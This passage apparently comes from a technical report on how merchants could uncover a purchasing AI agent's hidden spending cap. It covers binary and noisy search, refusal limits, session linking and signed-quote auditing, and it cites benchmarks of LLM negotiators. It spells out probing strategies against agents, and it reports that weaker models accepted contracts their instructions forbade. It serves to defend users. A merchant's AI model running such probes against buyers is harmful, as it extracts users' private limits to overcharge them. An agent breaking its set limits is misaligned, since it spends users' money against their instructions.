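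For every frontier model, the combined error in its estimates stayed level or grew over the ten rounds. Most of that error came from misjudging the counterpart's stance, so the models may still have learned something about the price limit. Accurate estimates didn't guarantee good deals. Grok 4.20 had the smallest combined error but got only a middling share of the gains.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits. This closed 18% of the gap to the best possible strategy for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than before. When the researchers revealed the traits themselves, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed essentially the whole gap. Models like these may therefore be poor at working out a limit but very good at exploiting one they know, which makes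 it more important to keep the cap out of anything the merchant can read, such as a payment token.

A seller can't use binary search to find the buyer's cap under the benchmark's rules, because offers can move only towards the other side. The seller therefore can't raise its price after learning that the buyer would pay more. Refusals are also less informative than those of a satisficing agent, which would accept any price within its limit, because the simulated counterpart sometimes turns such prices down.

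The counterpart's counter-offers, however, can reveal a lot about its limit. After each refusal, it moves some fraction of the way from its last offer to its limit. If the grinder agent had a cap of $183 and moved a quarter of the way each time, it might bid $103, then $123, then $138. The increases are $20 and $15, so the second is three-quarters of the first. If that ratio holds, future increases would add up to 15 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …) = $45, and $138 plus $45 is $183. The merchant could work out the exact cap from three bids, even though the agent had accepted nothing. In the benchmark, random noise and reactions to the other side's concessions make the pattern harder to detect, but a purchasing agent that bargains by a regular formula would risk revealing its cap this way.

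### When one offer should be enough

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a much simpler inference. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely.

In the theoretical solution, the seller makes a first offer that a buyer with high demand accepts and a buyer with low demand counters, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand, like a single threshold query. Ideal negotiators need 1.25 rounds on average, including the cases in which the buyer opens. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba averaged 2.98 rounds, even though their prompts contained the payoff formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand. The most capable models were the slowest, at 3.25 rounds, because they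 kept making and rejecting proposals where weaker models settled early. The models still agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations, and the contracts achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit before any cost of delay.

The study also supports the view that mainly older or weaker models break their limits. Each agent had instructions to reject contracts that would lose it money. One side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, 0.6% of those between middle-tier models, and none of those between the most capable.

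Limiting the agents to numerical offers, with no free text, had mixed effects. When GPT-5-mini negotiated against itself, the buyer's share of the profit rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's two stronger models, the change favoured the seller. Restricting a purchasing agent to structured offers prevents it from stating its cap, but doesn't necessarily get the user a better price.

### Training a seller to find the largest budget

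General-purpose models are poor at finding hidden budgets partly because their developers train them to be agreeable. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* shows how much specialised training can change this. The paper uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train a seller based on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model.

The seller has one item and three potential buyers, and negotiates with each privately. The buyers' budgets are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price, in random order. The seller can send seven messages, with at most three to any buyer, so it can't bargain at length with everyone. All the buyers open with bids of 25–30% of the list price, whatever their budgets, so the seller can infer little from the first bids.

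The reward rose linearly from 0 for a sale at cost to 1 for a sale at the list price or above. Failing to sell also scored 0, while selling below cost or breaking the format scored −1. The researchers then tested the sellers on 128 products that hadn't appeared in training.

| Seller | Sales completed | Share of the margin between cost and list price, per sale | Sales made to the buyer with the largest budget |
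|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Same model before training | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 63.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget little more often than the 33% expected by chance. The trained model's advantage appeared quite suddenly. It first learned not to sell below cost, then to complete more sales. It began to charge much above cost and reliably pick out the largest budget only after about 30 of the 72 training updates.

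The seller quoted the list price to several buyers and watched how their bids changed. In one negotiation over a stroller accessory listed at $34.99, a buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50. The seller focused on that buyer and accepted the last bid.

That buyer's budget was $38.37, so the seller had identified the best customer but not the most that customer could spend. It had no incentive to push the price higher, because its reward stopped rising at the list price. The experiment shows that a trained model can rank hidden budgets, which is easier than locating one to the dollar. A merchant that trained a seller without this cap on the reward, against agents with generous budgets, might get a more worrying result.

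The second test was less controlled, with five buyers, nine messages, budgets from 40% to 115% of the list price, and no restriction on opening bids. The trained seller captured 77% of the margin per sale, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1. It completed fewer sales (71% against 95%) but had a higher average reward (0.54 against 0.40).

In this test, the buyer with the largest budget made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The buyers were models trained in negotiation, yet their opening bids still reflected their budgets. A purchasing agent that only accepts or refuses the merchant's prices makes no opening bid, so it doesn't reveal its budget in this way.

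### How these tests differ from a search for the cap

In every test that involves a sale, an acceptance is final, so the seller can't get the non-binding replies that make binary search possible. The tests also differ in other ways from a real search for a buyer's spending cap.

| Test | Length | Difference from a search for a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 30 rounds | The seller bargains in free text, without a search plan |
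| Alavi and Nozari | Up to 4 turns | A third model estimates the limit from the transcript, with no price testing |
| Lei | Up to 5 offers | The buyer's limit changes randomly between rounds and falls as the buyer tires |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 10 rounds | Prices can move in only one direction, and some refusals are random |
| Liang and Xu | Up to 10 rounds | The seller has only two possibilities to tell apart |
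| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | 7 messages for three buyers | The seller looks for the best buyer, with no reward for charging above the list price |

The poor performance of untrained sellers also gives users little protection. A merchant could use a language model for the conversation but set prices with a few lines of ordinary code that run a binary search or lower the price step by step. PrefBench's concession rule beat all three language models by a wide margin.

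Whether such a search works therefore depends mostly on the buyer's agent. The main unknown is whether the agent will answer consistently, become suspicious or leave when a merchant keeps offering the same product at different prices. The nearest evidence is again from Zhu and colleagues, who found that buyer agents often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, sometimes until the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, especially with small budgets. An agent that stays that long gives a merchant plenty of time to search, but these models were weak even by 2025 standards, and current ones may stop sooner.

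Researchers could easily test whether a binary search reveals a current agent's cap. They could give the agent a cap of $183, have a script quote the search's seven prices, and compare the result with the cap. Even if the agent answered each quote correctly 95% of the time, all seven answers would be right in only about 70% of searches, assuming its errors were independent.

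## Limits on attempts and separate sessions

The simplest defence is for the agent to stop answering after a set number of offers. A merchant needs seven replies to find the grinder buyer's $183 cap by binary search, so if the agent stops sooner, the merchant learns only a range that contains the cap. The width of that range depends on whether the agent counts every offer towards the limit or only the offers it refuses.

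### A limit on all offers

If the agent considers only three offers, its yes-or-no replies can form 2³ = 8 sequences, so the merchant can divide the 128 possible caps into eight ranges of $16. After the first three offers of the binary search, for instance, the merchant knows the cap is between $180 and $195.

A limit of three offers protects the user less than it seems to. If the agent will still buy at a price it has already accepted, the merchant can charge $180, only $3 less than after a full search. A limit of one or two offers protects the user much more. Averaged over all 128 caps, a merchant that charges the bottom of the remaining range gets $7.50 less than the cap after three offers, $15.50 less after two and $31.50 less after one.

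### A limit on refusals

An agent could instead count only refusals toward the limit. The merchant's task then matches the egg-drop puzzle, in which someone with a few identical eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives the fall. An accepted price corresponds to an egg that survives and can be dropped again, and a refusal corresponds to an egg that breaks.

Let V(n, k) be the largest number of caps the merchant can tell apart with n offers and k refusals left. It quotes a price. If the agent accepts, the merchant has n − 1 offers and k refusals left to search the caps at or above that price. If the agent refuses, it has n − 1 offers and k − 1 refusals left to search the caps below. Therefore:

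V(n, k) = V(n − 1, k) + V(n − 1, k − 1)

A merchant with no offers or no refusals left can't divide the range any further, so V(0, k) and V(n, 0) are both 1. The solution is:

V(n, k) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n offers the agent refuses. The formula satisfies the recurrence because C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (2026) gives the same sum without the first term because it counts floors, and k floors separate k + 1 possible answers.

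With up to three refusals, a merchant can use nine offers to distinguish 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 possible caps, just enough for the grinder. Eight offers are enough for only 93.

| Refusals allowed | Offers needed to find any of 128 caps | Ranges the merchant can separate with seven offers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 29 |
| 1 | 127 | 8 |

With a limit of three refusals, the merchant needs only two extra offers. With a limit of two, it has to raise its price by smaller amounts each time. It quotes $116, $131, $145, $158, $170 and $181, which the agent accepts, then $191, which the agent refuses. It then goes up from $182 in steps of $1 and finds the cap with its tenth offer. With a limit of one, it has to start at the bottom of the range and go up $1 at a time.

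Even a limit of one refusal works best alongside a limit on total offers, since a merchant's software can easily make 127 offers. If an agent allows seven offers but only one refusal, the merchant can place the spending cap in one of eight ranges, the same number as if the agent allowed three offers with no limit on refusals.

The agent shouldn't reset its count of refusals after an acceptance. *Two eggs any style* (2022) analyses a version of the egg-drop puzzle in which the supply of eggs is restored each time an egg survives a drop. An agent that stops only after two refusals in a row gives the merchant the same advantage. The number of caps the merchant can distinguish then grows like the Fibonacci numbers, and the merchant needs nine offers instead of 16.

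The effect of a limit on refusals also depends on what the agent does after the last one permitted. If it leaves the shop, a merchant that wants the sale can't risk that refusal, so a limit of three refusals works like a limit of two. If the agent will still buy at an earlier price, the merchant can use all three.

All these figures assume that the merchant can raise its price after an acceptance. If the first acceptance is binding, the merchant has to start high and come down, and three offers can divide the possible caps into only four ranges of $32. With prices of $196, $164 and $132, it sells the grinder for $164. The user therefore gains more from an agent that buys whenever it accepts than from a limit of three non-binding offers, which leads to a price of $180.

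### Limits on time

An expiry time limits the number of offers only if each offer takes time. Software can exchange hundreds of quotes within the one-hour life of AP2's sample mandates. If the agent considers at most one new quote every 20 minutes, it considers only three in that hour. The merchant and the credential provider can enforce the expiry time, but only the agent can enforce the delay between quotes.

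Short expiry doesn't suit every task. One instruction in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months. The documentation recommends the shortest workable expiry but also calls mandates "long-lived". It advises developers to let users manage their active mandates and to notify users while the agent works.

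A refusal limit doesn't suit such a task either, because the agent has to turn down the current price until the price drops. The agent can instead watch the shop's public page and open a checkout only when it is ready to buy. The merchant then sees one acceptance, at a price it was offering to everyone, instead of a series of refusals.

### One mandate at a time

Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must wait for a receipt rejecting it before presenting another. This prevents an agent from using one approval to buy several things, for example after a malicious web page has manipulated it. The rule doesn't limit quotes, because the agent refuses a quote before presenting any mandate.

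A merchant could even use the rejection receipt to continue a search. For example, it quotes $150, and the agent accepts by sending a mandate and a payment token. The merchant now knows that the cap is at least $150. It then rejects the valid mandate and quotes $164, which avoids completing the first sale, just as leaving the payment token unused would.

The merchant would have to give a false error code to do this. AP2 defines `invalid_credential` and `invalid_mandate` as terminal errors, so an agent that receives one should end the purchase instead of considering a higher price. After `unresolved_constraint`, the agent can ask the user to approve the checkout directly. Either response stops the merchant's search for the cap. An agent that retries instead should at least count the rejection towards its limit on offers.

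A merchant can also obstruct the agent by sending no receipt. The agent then can't safely use the mandate elsewhere, which is another reason to keep the expiry short.

AP2 makes the agent responsible for waiting, but it doesn't rely on the language model to obey. The conventional software that checks mandates can enforce the wait, and developers must prevent the model from tampering with the receipts. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates.

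### Card-network limits on repeated attempts

Visa and Mastercard charge fees when merchants retry declined payments too often. These retry limits apply only to payments that reach the card network, so they don't count quotes the agent refuses or carts it abandons. Most of them also count only attempts for the same amount, so they do little to stop a merchant from searching for the spending cap by attempting payments of different amounts.

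| Network | Attempts allowed before a fee | Attempts that count together | US fee per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 20 retries in 30 days | Same card, merchant and amount | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Mastercard, daily | 10 in 24 hours | Same card and merchant; guides disagree on whether the amount must match | $0.50 |
| Mastercard, monthly | 35 in 30 days | Same card and merchant, and in most guides the same amount | $0.50 |

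PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* is the source for the fees. Visa originally allowed 15 retries, according to its *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020). It raised the limit to 20 on 25 May 2025, according to Cielo's *What are transaction retries?*. On 25 April 2026, it raised its fee for retries between world regions from $0.15 to $0.25, according to *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026). Visa allows no retries after declines that the issuer will never reverse, such as for a closed account, but it allows them after declines for insufficient funds (code 51) or an exceeded limit (code 61).

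Mastercard's daily limit comes closest to catching a merchant's search for the spending cap. Its 2020 bulletin for Latin America, *New Developments for Transaction Processing Excellence*, tells merchants' banks to stop after ten declines on the same card at the same merchant, and doesn't mention the amount. TabaPay's *Excessive Retry Rules* describes the limit the same way, but PayPal counts only declines for the same amount.

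Even the strictest reading wouldn't stop a binary search for the grinder buyer's cap, because the search takes seven attempts and only three of them exceed $183. Cielo says that Mastercard's daily fee in Brazil starts at the eighth retry, so the search would cost nothing extra there. In the United States, a merchant that exceeded a limit would pay at most about 50 cents per attempt, while finding the cap could be worth $43.

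An attempt below the cap produces an approval, which the merchant would have to reverse before trying again. According to Cielo, Mastercard monitors reversed approvals only for amounts under about $1. Merchants use such payments to check whether a card works, and a search for a spending cap would use much larger ones.

The networks could count attempts regardless of amount. Mastercard has already changed a related rule this way. Since 1 January 2026, a merchant that retries a card after being told not to can incur a fee even if it changes the amount, according to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*. That rule covers cases such as cancelled payment plans, so it wouldn't apply to most declines for exceeding a spending limit. A card issuer could protect its customers sooner by blocking a merchant after two or three declines for different amounts.

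### Who can enforce each limit

The agent receives every offer, so it can enforce the most useful limits itself. The company that runs the agent can add another check because it sees how the same merchant treats many customers.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Probes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | The agent or the company that runs it | The first few offers, which reveal the most |
| Refusals | The agent or the company that runs it | Price increases that the agent accepts without buying |
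| Mandate expiry | The merchant, credential provider and payment processor | Anything before the expiry time |
| One mandate at a time | The agent's conventional software, with checks by the credential provider or network | Quotes the agent refuses, and new quotes after a false rejection |
| Card retries | The card network, through fees, or the issuer, by blocking payments | Quotes, abandoned carts and, under most rules, attempts for different amounts |

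### What links one session to another

A limit on offers that resets each session protects the cap only if the merchant can't link the sessions. An agent that allows three offers per session gives the merchant nine over three linked sessions, which is more than enough to find the cap. If the sessions appear to come from three different customers, the merchant can't combine the replies, because an acceptance at $180 and a refusal at $196 could come from one customer with a cap of $400 and another with a cap of $110.

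The agent knows which visits belong to the same purchase, so its own count should cover the whole task. Separate sessions then provide a second layer of protection, but several things can link them:

- Accounts and loyalty numbers identify the user from the start, including in sessions that end in a refusal.
- Delivery addresses, email addresses and phone numbers do the same as soon as the agent provides them.
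- A referral code can show that two visits began with the same click. UCP has a checkout field for these codes and another for data that the agent's platform supplies to help prevent abuse.
- The agent's public key appears in every open mandate under AP2. If the agent presents the same mandate twice, or uses one key for several mandates, a merchant can link the attempts.
- A shared payment token from Stripe includes a card fingerprint, a code that stays the same when the user pays with the same card. It also includes the card's last four digits and expiry date, and can include the cardholder's name and billing address.

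A merchant gets a card fingerprint only after the agent accepts an offer, so the fingerprint can link completed purchases to each other but not to abandoned carts. If nothing else links the sessions, the merchant learns only that the cap was at least the highest price paid with this card. The merchant needs an account, an address or some other clue to connect a refusal with the same user.

Not every signature identifies a person. Under UCP, the merchant retrieves a public profile of the agent's platform, which may be the same for millions of users. AP2 has two models for signing mandates. In the first, the company behind the agent signs them for its users. In the second, the user signs with a digital credential, and AP2's example of this model reveals the card's last four digits and an identifier for the credential. A merchant that received the same identifier twice would know both purchases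 were signed with the same credential.

Agents can remove some of these links by creating a new key for each mandate, using a different virtual card for each purchase, and shopping as a guest. UCP also lets an agent give a rough location first and add detail later. A town or postcode is usually enough to estimate delivery, so the merchant doesn't need the street address until the agent has decided to buy. The merchant can still easily link repeat deliveries to the same home.

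Timing can link two sessions even without an identifier. Suppose a shop gets two visits a day for this model of grinder. The chance that an unrelated customer arrives in any given five-minute period is about 0.7%, so two visits within five minutes probably come from the same agent. The sessions are harder to link if the agent waits longer between visits or shops for a product that many other people are also buying.

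### Merchants that pool their data

Limiting the number of offers each merchant can make fails if merchants share what they learn. Suppose the agent allows each shop three offers. The first shop finds that the cap is between $180 and $195 and tells a second shop. The second shop quotes $188 and $184, which the agent refuses, and then $182, which it accepts. The second shop now knows that the cap is $182 or $183, although neither shop has exceeded its limit.

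The shops must also recognise the agent as the same customer. An address or a card makes this easy. Companies that already serve many shops, such as marketplaces, payment processors and suppliers of pricing software, may be best placed to do it. One owner could also run several shops under different names.

Competing shops have a reason not to cooperate. If the first shop asks $180 for the grinder, the second can win the sale by asking $175, so knowing the cap is worth much less when the agent can compare prices. The risk is greatest when the shops have the same owner or use the same software to set prices.

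An agent can respond by limiting the total number of offers across the whole task. With a limit of three, merchants can divide the possible caps into at most eight ranges, even if they share every answer, but the agent can compare only three prices. It might do better to get one final quote from each shop and buy the cheapest, without telling any shop whether its price was affordable.

### What unlinked sessions still reveal

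Merchants can learn how caps vary across their customers without identifying anyone. Suppose a merchant quotes each of three prices to 1,000 different agents, all acting for different users:

| Price | Agents that accept | Average revenue per agent |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | 85% | $119 |
| $175 | 72% | $126 |
| $200 | 30% | $60 |

If the merchant can supply the grinder at no cost, it earns the most by raising the price to $175 for everyone. The user with the $183 cap then pays $35 more than before, although the merchant knows nothing about that user in particular. The 13% of customers whose caps are at least $140 but less than $175 can no longer buy the grinder. Session isolation prevents a merchant from setting a price based on one person's cap, but the merchant can still raise the price for everyone in response to high caps among its customers.

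Merchants can also use data from unlinked sessions to learn which caps are common, which makes later searches faster. If nearly all users choose one of four amounts, two offers are enough to identify the cap, so even an agent that allows only three offers would reveal it exactly.

### Signed quotes as evidence

A merchant that quotes different prices for the same grinder may leave evidence. When a checkout uses AP2, UCP requires the merchant to sign every checkout response, including the items and the price. The agent can keep signed copies of the quotes it refused as well as the one it accepted, so the merchant can't later deny making those quotes.

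An auditor could check whether prices change in response to the agent's replies. A merchant running a binary search raises the price after every acceptance and lowers it after every refusal. Seven offers include six price changes, and if each were equally likely to go up or down regardless of the reply, all six would fit this pattern in one session out of 64 on average. A company that runs many agents could check whether the pattern recurs across a merchant's customers.

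The merchant signs its quotes, but nobody signs the agent's refusals, so the auditor can't use signatures to confirm what the agent refused. UCP's checkout has an optional expiry time and no creation time, so the auditor may not be able to tell the order of the signed quotes. The agent's company would have to keep its own log of the replies and times, and a merchant could dispute it. A timestamp from an independent service would make the log more convincing.

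Prices can also differ for honest reasons, such as changes in delivery, tax or stock levels, or a customer's coupon. The signed checkout lists the items and each part of the total separately, so an auditor can compare item prices without tax or delivery. A merchant could still disguise a search for the cap by changing the product slightly or by discussing prices in chat before creating a checkout.

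Credential providers see both the cap and the final price, so they could instead check how often a merchant's customers pay close to their caps. If caps are spread evenly from $100 to $227, only about 5% of the people who buy a grinder at a fixed price of $140 have a cap of $143 or less. A merchant whose customers nearly all pay within $3 of their caps is probably finding those caps somehow. This test works even if the merchant read the caps from a payment token instead of probing for them. It could wrongly implicate a shop whose customers check the price first and set their caps just above it, so the auditor should compare shops that sell the same product.

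Nobody is currently required to run such checks. AP2 explains how to verify mandates and receipts in a dispute, but doesn't specify how long companies should keep them or how an investigator should obtain them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, could fill these gaps. Google and Mastercard have given it AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). To help detect a search for a spending cap, Verifiable Intent's record would also need to include the prices that agents refused.

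Such a record would create its own privacy risk, because anyone who could read all the quotes and replies could work out the caps. Auditors could reduce this risk by first receiving only the merchant's signed quotes, without customers' names or caps, and requesting the replies only if the prices looked suspicious.

### What the limits cost honest buyers and sellers

An honest merchant may need to show several totals before it has a final price. The grinder costs $140, delivery adds $9, tax changes the total once the agent gives a postcode, and a coupon reduces it. An agent that counted each total as an offer would use up a limit of three before it saw the final price. UCP marks a checkout as "incomplete" until the agent can pay, so the agent could count only the totals shown after that point. It should also avoid accepting or refusing the earlier totals, or the merchant could use them to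 test the spending cap without using up the limit.

Refusal limits can also prevent a sale that both sides would have accepted. If a merchant opens at $196 and comes down by $32 at a time, a user with a $110 cap can afford only the fourth price, $100, and an agent that leaves after three refusals never receives that offer. A merchant that knows the limit might start lower, but an honest merchant may not know the agent is about to leave. The agent could say at the start how many quotes it will consider, which encourages the merchant to make its best offer early and reveals nothing about the cap.

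Short mandates make users approve the same task more often. Someone waiting for concert tickets might have to renew permission every day, and the agent would miss the tickets if they went on sale just after the mandate expired. Users may also start approving frequent requests without reading them.

A buyer who uses separate sessions loses benefits that depend on being recognised, such as loyalty discounts. Merchants also lose information they use to detect fraud, and a customer with no history, a new card number and a new key can look like a thief. AP2 lets merchants deal only with agents they trust, so a shop may turn away an agent that reveals too little about itself. A buyer could reasonably choose to be recognised in shops with fixed public prices and stay anonymous in shops that quote each customer individually.

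## Withholding the reason for a refusal

An agent that answers "over budget" to an offer of a $200 grinder reveals that its cap is below $200. If it says only "no", the merchant can't rule out a cap above $200, because the agent may have refused for another reason, such as a better offer elsewhere, slow delivery, or a change in the user's request.

This uncertainty affects only refusals. If software enforces the cap, an acceptance still proves that the cap is at least the price. Withholding reasons only makes it harder for the merchant to know whether it could charge more.

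### How much each reply reveals

Suppose the agent refuses every price above its cap and also refuses affordable offers with probability q, for reasons unrelated to price. In information theory, this is a Z-channel, in which one of two signals always arrives correctly and the other sometimes changes into it. In guessing games, it is called a "half-lie", because only one of the two answers can be false.

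Let a be the probability, as far as the merchant knows, that the next price is affordable. The agent then accepts with probability a(1 − q). On average, its reply carries this many bits of information about the cap:

H(a(1 − q)) − a × H(q)

Here H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first term measures how unsure the merchant is about the reply, and the second subtracts the part that comes from random refusals. If the merchant chooses its prices to maximise this amount, the result is the channel's capacity, which Lebedev, Lebedev and Polyanskii (2020), in *Two-stage coding over the Z-channel*, give as:

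log₂(1 + (1 − q) × q^(q/(1 − q)))

At q = 0.2, the capacity is about 0.62 bits per reply. Identifying one of 128 caps takes 7 bits, so the merchant needs roughly 11 replies instead of 7. At q = 0.5, it needs roughly 22.

The search slows further if acceptances can be wrong as well as refusals. This can happen if the agent sometimes agrees in conversation to a price above its cap, before any software has checked the amount. If every reply is wrong with probability p, the channel capacity is 1 − H(p) bits per reply, where H is the binary entropy function.

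| Error rate | Offers needed if only refusals can be wrong | Offers needed if both replies can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 13 |
| 20% | 11 | 25 |
| 50% | 22 | No search works |

If an agent gives the wrong reply half the time, both above and below its cap, the merchant can learn nothing about the cap from its replies. If the agent wrongly refuses half the offers within its cap but never accepts one above it, the merchant can still narrow down the cap, because the cap must be at least as high as any accepted price. Accepting some offers above the cap would hide it better, but the user set the cap to prevent such purchases.

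The numbers in the table are long-run rates, which apply to very long searches where lucky and unlucky replies even out. A merchant needs more offers than these rates imply to be confident about a single cap.

The capacity also limits what a merchant can learn from a few offers, so withholding reasons works well with a limit on the number of offers. Three replies carry at most 3 bits if the agent explains its refusals. If it doesn't, they carry at most 1.9 bits at q = 0.2 and 1 bit at q = 0.5.

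### Noisy binary search

An ordinary binary search can't recover from a misleading refusal. With a $183 cap, the merchant's seven offers include four that the agent can afford, and the merchant finds the cap only if the agent accepts all four. At q = 0.2, this happens 41% of the time. Otherwise the merchant's estimate is too low, and the average estimate across all searches is about $175. At q = 0.5, the merchant finds the cap only 6% of the time, and the average estimate is $154.

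A merchant that expects misleading refusals can use noisy binary search instead, which never completely trusts a refusal:

1. Give every possible cap a probability. In the grinder example, each of the 128 caps starts at 1/128.
2. Quote a price that divides the total probability roughly in half.
3. If the agent accepts, set the probability of every cap below that price to zero. If it refuses, multiply the probability of every cap at or above that price by q.
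4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and choose the next price from them.
5. Stop when one cap, or a narrow enough range, is sufficiently likely.

If both replies can be wrong, the merchant multiplies the caps that fit the reply by 1 − p and the others by p.

With one-sided errors, the best price is slightly above the middle, because only an affordable price can produce a misleading reply. *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the best split when the two kinds of error have different rates. If false acceptances almost never happen and q = 0.2, the merchant should quote a price that the agent has about a 44% chance of affording. The first quote for the grinder is then $172 instead of $164. The gain is small, since the middle price would still yield 0.61 bits.

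In the following example, q is 0.2 and the cap is $183. The agent refuses the first offer for some reason other than price.

| Offer | Price | Reply | Probability that the cap is at least $172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | | | 44% |
| 1 | $172 | Refuses, although it can afford the price | 13% |
| 2 | $147 | Accepts | 31% |
| 3 | $167 | Accepts | 69% |
| 4 | $193 | Refuses | 53% |
| 5 | $177 | Accepts | 100% |

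The merchant recovers from the misleading refusal without repeating the $172 offer. Each accepted offer just below $172 rules out caps that would have explained the refusal, so it becomes more likely that the agent refused for another reason. After five offers, there is a 70% chance that the cap is between $177 and $192.

Engineers developed this idea for sending messages over unreliable lines. In a scheme by Michael Horstein, the sender repeatedly indicates whether a hidden number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution. Shayevitz and Feder (2009), in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching*, proved a longstanding conjecture that this scheme reaches the line's capacity when either answer can be received incorrectly. A purchasing agent that answers a merchant's quotes acts like Horstein's sender, with its cap as the hidden number, although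 it isn't trying to reveal the cap.

The merchant also needs to know q, which it can estimate by quoting many different agents a price that nearly all of them can afford and counting the refusals. If its estimate is too low, it gives up on higher prices too easily, and if it is too high, it wastes offers on retesting them. Shayevitz and Feder also calculate how much slower their method becomes when its user assumes the wrong kind of errors.

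### How many offers a reliable search takes

Most research on noisy binary search concerns two-sided errors. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a nearly optimal method in 1974, but computer scientists largely overlooked it because the paper was in Russian, as Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025) recount in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*. If all n caps are equally likely and the merchant accepts a probability δ of getting the wrong answer, the 1974 method needs on average at most this many offers:

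(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

Dereniowski and colleagues replace the third term in the brackets with the number 3. For 128 caps, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, both formulas give about 27 offers, twice the long-run figure of 13. The newer bound is better when errors are rare, giving 16 offers at a 1% error rate, compared with 20 for the 1974 bound. The 1974 bound grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, although the search becomes easier.

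These formulas are guarantees, so a real search may take fewer offers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) proves upper and lower bounds that match for very large searches. Its formula gives about 16 offers for the grinder at a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, but it leaves out smaller terms that matter with only 128 candidates.

Late in a noisy search, once a single cap has most of the probability, no price splits the probability evenly. Dereniowski and colleagues then choose at random between the two prices that come closest to an even split. Yang and colleagues instead switch to a confirmation phase that tests only the leading candidate. If the cap is enforced, one acceptance at $183 proves that it is at least $183, but no number of refusals at $184 proves that it isn't higher.

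A merchant could also run a binary search and repeat each refused price. At q = 0.2, it could move on after the first acceptance or the third refusal at each price. This takes about 15 offers on average and finds the exact cap 97% of the time. At q = 0.5, allowing six refusals at each price takes about 28 offers and succeeds 95% of the time.

Repeating offers also works when both acceptances and refusals can be wrong, but the merchant must then repeat accepted offers as well as refused ones. It can quote each price until acceptances outnumber refusals by three, or the reverse. By Gu and Xu's analysis, at a 10% error rate this takes at most 3.75 offers per price on average, or about 26 for a full search, and the result is right at least 99% of the time.

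So far, the error rate has been the same at every price. In practice, an agent may refuse more often as the price rises, because more shops are cheaper. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) studies a search in which each price has its own unknown chance of acceptance. It suggests several uses, including finding the highest price that will still produce a given volume of sales. The number of offers grows in proportion to log n and to 1/ε², where ε is the error the merchant tolerates in the acceptance rate, so halving ε quadruples the number of offers.

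Karp and Kleinberg give two methods. One keeps a weight for each candidate, much like the probabilities above, and the other returns to an earlier price when later replies suggest a mistake. Both avoid a drawback of repetition, which is that each comparison must be more reliable as the number of comparisons grows. That advantage is purely theoretical for the grinder. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of the two methods overtakes repetition only when the number of candidates has about 100 billion digits. Their own method beat repetition in experiments with 1,000 or more candidates, and needed 2.3 times fewer samples than repetition with a billion. A merchant with 128 candidates loses little by using the simplest approach.

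### When repeating an offer teaches nothing

Repeating an offer helps the merchant infer the cap only if the agent's reason for refusing can change between offers. For example, if a grinder would arrive too late, the agent will refuse the same offer every time.

After the refusal at $172, there was a 13% chance that the agent could afford that price. If each refusal has an independent cause, a second one lowers the chance to 3%, and a third to 0.6%. If the reason for the first refusal persists, the chance stays at 13% however often the merchant asks.

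The merchant can resolve this by changing only the price. It offers the same product and delivery at $100, the lowest cap in its range. If the agent refuses again, something other than price is wrong. If it accepts, the price was the reason it refused $172. The merchant can then quote $172 once more, in case the user changed the request between the two offers. An agent whose refusals all come from one lasting problem therefore gains little by withholding the reason, because one or two extra offers reveal the problem.

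The comparison costs the merchant much more when acceptances are binding. To find out why the agent refused $172, the merchant would have to sell the grinder for $100, which is $40 below the ordinary price.

An agent might instead remember its reply to each price and give the same one if the merchant asks again. Suppose it decides once for each affordable price whether to refuse, and refuses with probability q. Repeating $183 is then useless, but the merchant can try $182. The highest price the agent will accept is on average 25 cents below the cap at q = 0.2, and $1 below it at q = 0.5. Similarly, Gu and Xu cite work on sorting in which each pair of items can be compared only once, which makes a fully correct order impossible to guarantee but still allows an approximately correct one.

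### What gives the reason away

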